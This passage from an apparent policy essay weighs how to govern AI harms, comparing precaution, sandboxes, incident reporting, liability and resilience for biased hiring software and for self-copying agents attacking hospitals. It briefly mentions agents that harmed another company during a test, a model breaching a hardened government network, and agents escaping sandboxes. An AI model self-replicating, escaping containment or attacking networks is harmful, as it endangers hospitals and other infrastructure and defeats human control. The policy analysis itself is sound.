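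The summary's best evidence comes from road safety. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles for decades, then began to fall around 1970 even though traffic kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. This is good evidence that society can adapt to a dangerous technology. But society had decades to learn from crashes that were frequent, visible and each limited to one place, and it might have none of those advantages in a fast AI attack.

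Recent events also challenge some of Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism. They expected dangerous systems to fail in less important settings before anyone trusted them with serious decisions. The Hugging Face agents did fail during a test, but the test harmed another company. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to help defenders find and fix weaknesses, which may still prove right. But GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's hardened network, which had no active defenders, is worrying for small hospitals without a security team.

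Governments have reasons to neglect resilience. Mengesha describes it as a public good, because everyone benefits but only a few organisations bear the cost. Each therefore waits for the others to pay. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience requires cooperation among lawmakers, agencies and many other organisations, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies.

One response is to make the benefits of preventing accidents more obvious. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging accidents are probably inevitable when unpredictable AI becomes part of complex, closely connected systems. A country that gains $100 billion from AI and loses $60 billion to accidents would end up behind one that gains $80 billion and loses $20 billion. The argument rests on hypothetical scenarios, so it doesn't show how large these losses will be.

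Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for particular emergencies. A cloud company might say in advance when it would disconnect computers running self-copying agents. The registry could reveal that two organisations each expected the other to act. Nobody has tried it for AI, although nuclear safety and public health have agreed procedures for warning others and coordinating a response.

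California announced a programme in August 2026 to protect critical infrastructure from AI-assisted cyberattacks (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program*, 2026). The programme is too new to judge. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested.

### Matching the approach to the harm

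| Approach | Five retailers reject the same people | Self-copying agents shut down hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Blocks a useful program because of a harm that money can partly repair | Could prevent the first disaster, if every capable developer complies |
| Staged release and sandboxes | Likely to miss the problem until many employers use the program | Help only if the agents can't escape from the early stages |
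| Incident reporting | Works if someone combines the retailers' results | Near misses can give a warning, but a report after the attack comes too late |
| Liability and insurance | Could compensate Maria if she can prove the cause | The losses may exceed what the developer and its insurer can pay |
| Resilience | Human review and other employers give her another chance | Backups and separated networks limit the damage |

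Regulators can reasonably allow the hiring program to be used, collect results and compensate people later, because the harm is slow and partly reversible. For the self-copying agents, most of the useful work has to happen before release, and resilience is needed in case that work fails.

Harms that develop slowly but are hard to reverse may be the most difficult to address through policy. Suppose doctors rely on a sepsis alarm for ten years and gradually lose the ability to recognise sepsis without it. Precaution would have seemed excessive at the start, and there might never be an incident to report or a clear case to take to court. A hospital could catch the decline by testing its doctors every year without the alarm, as long as it started while they still had the skill.
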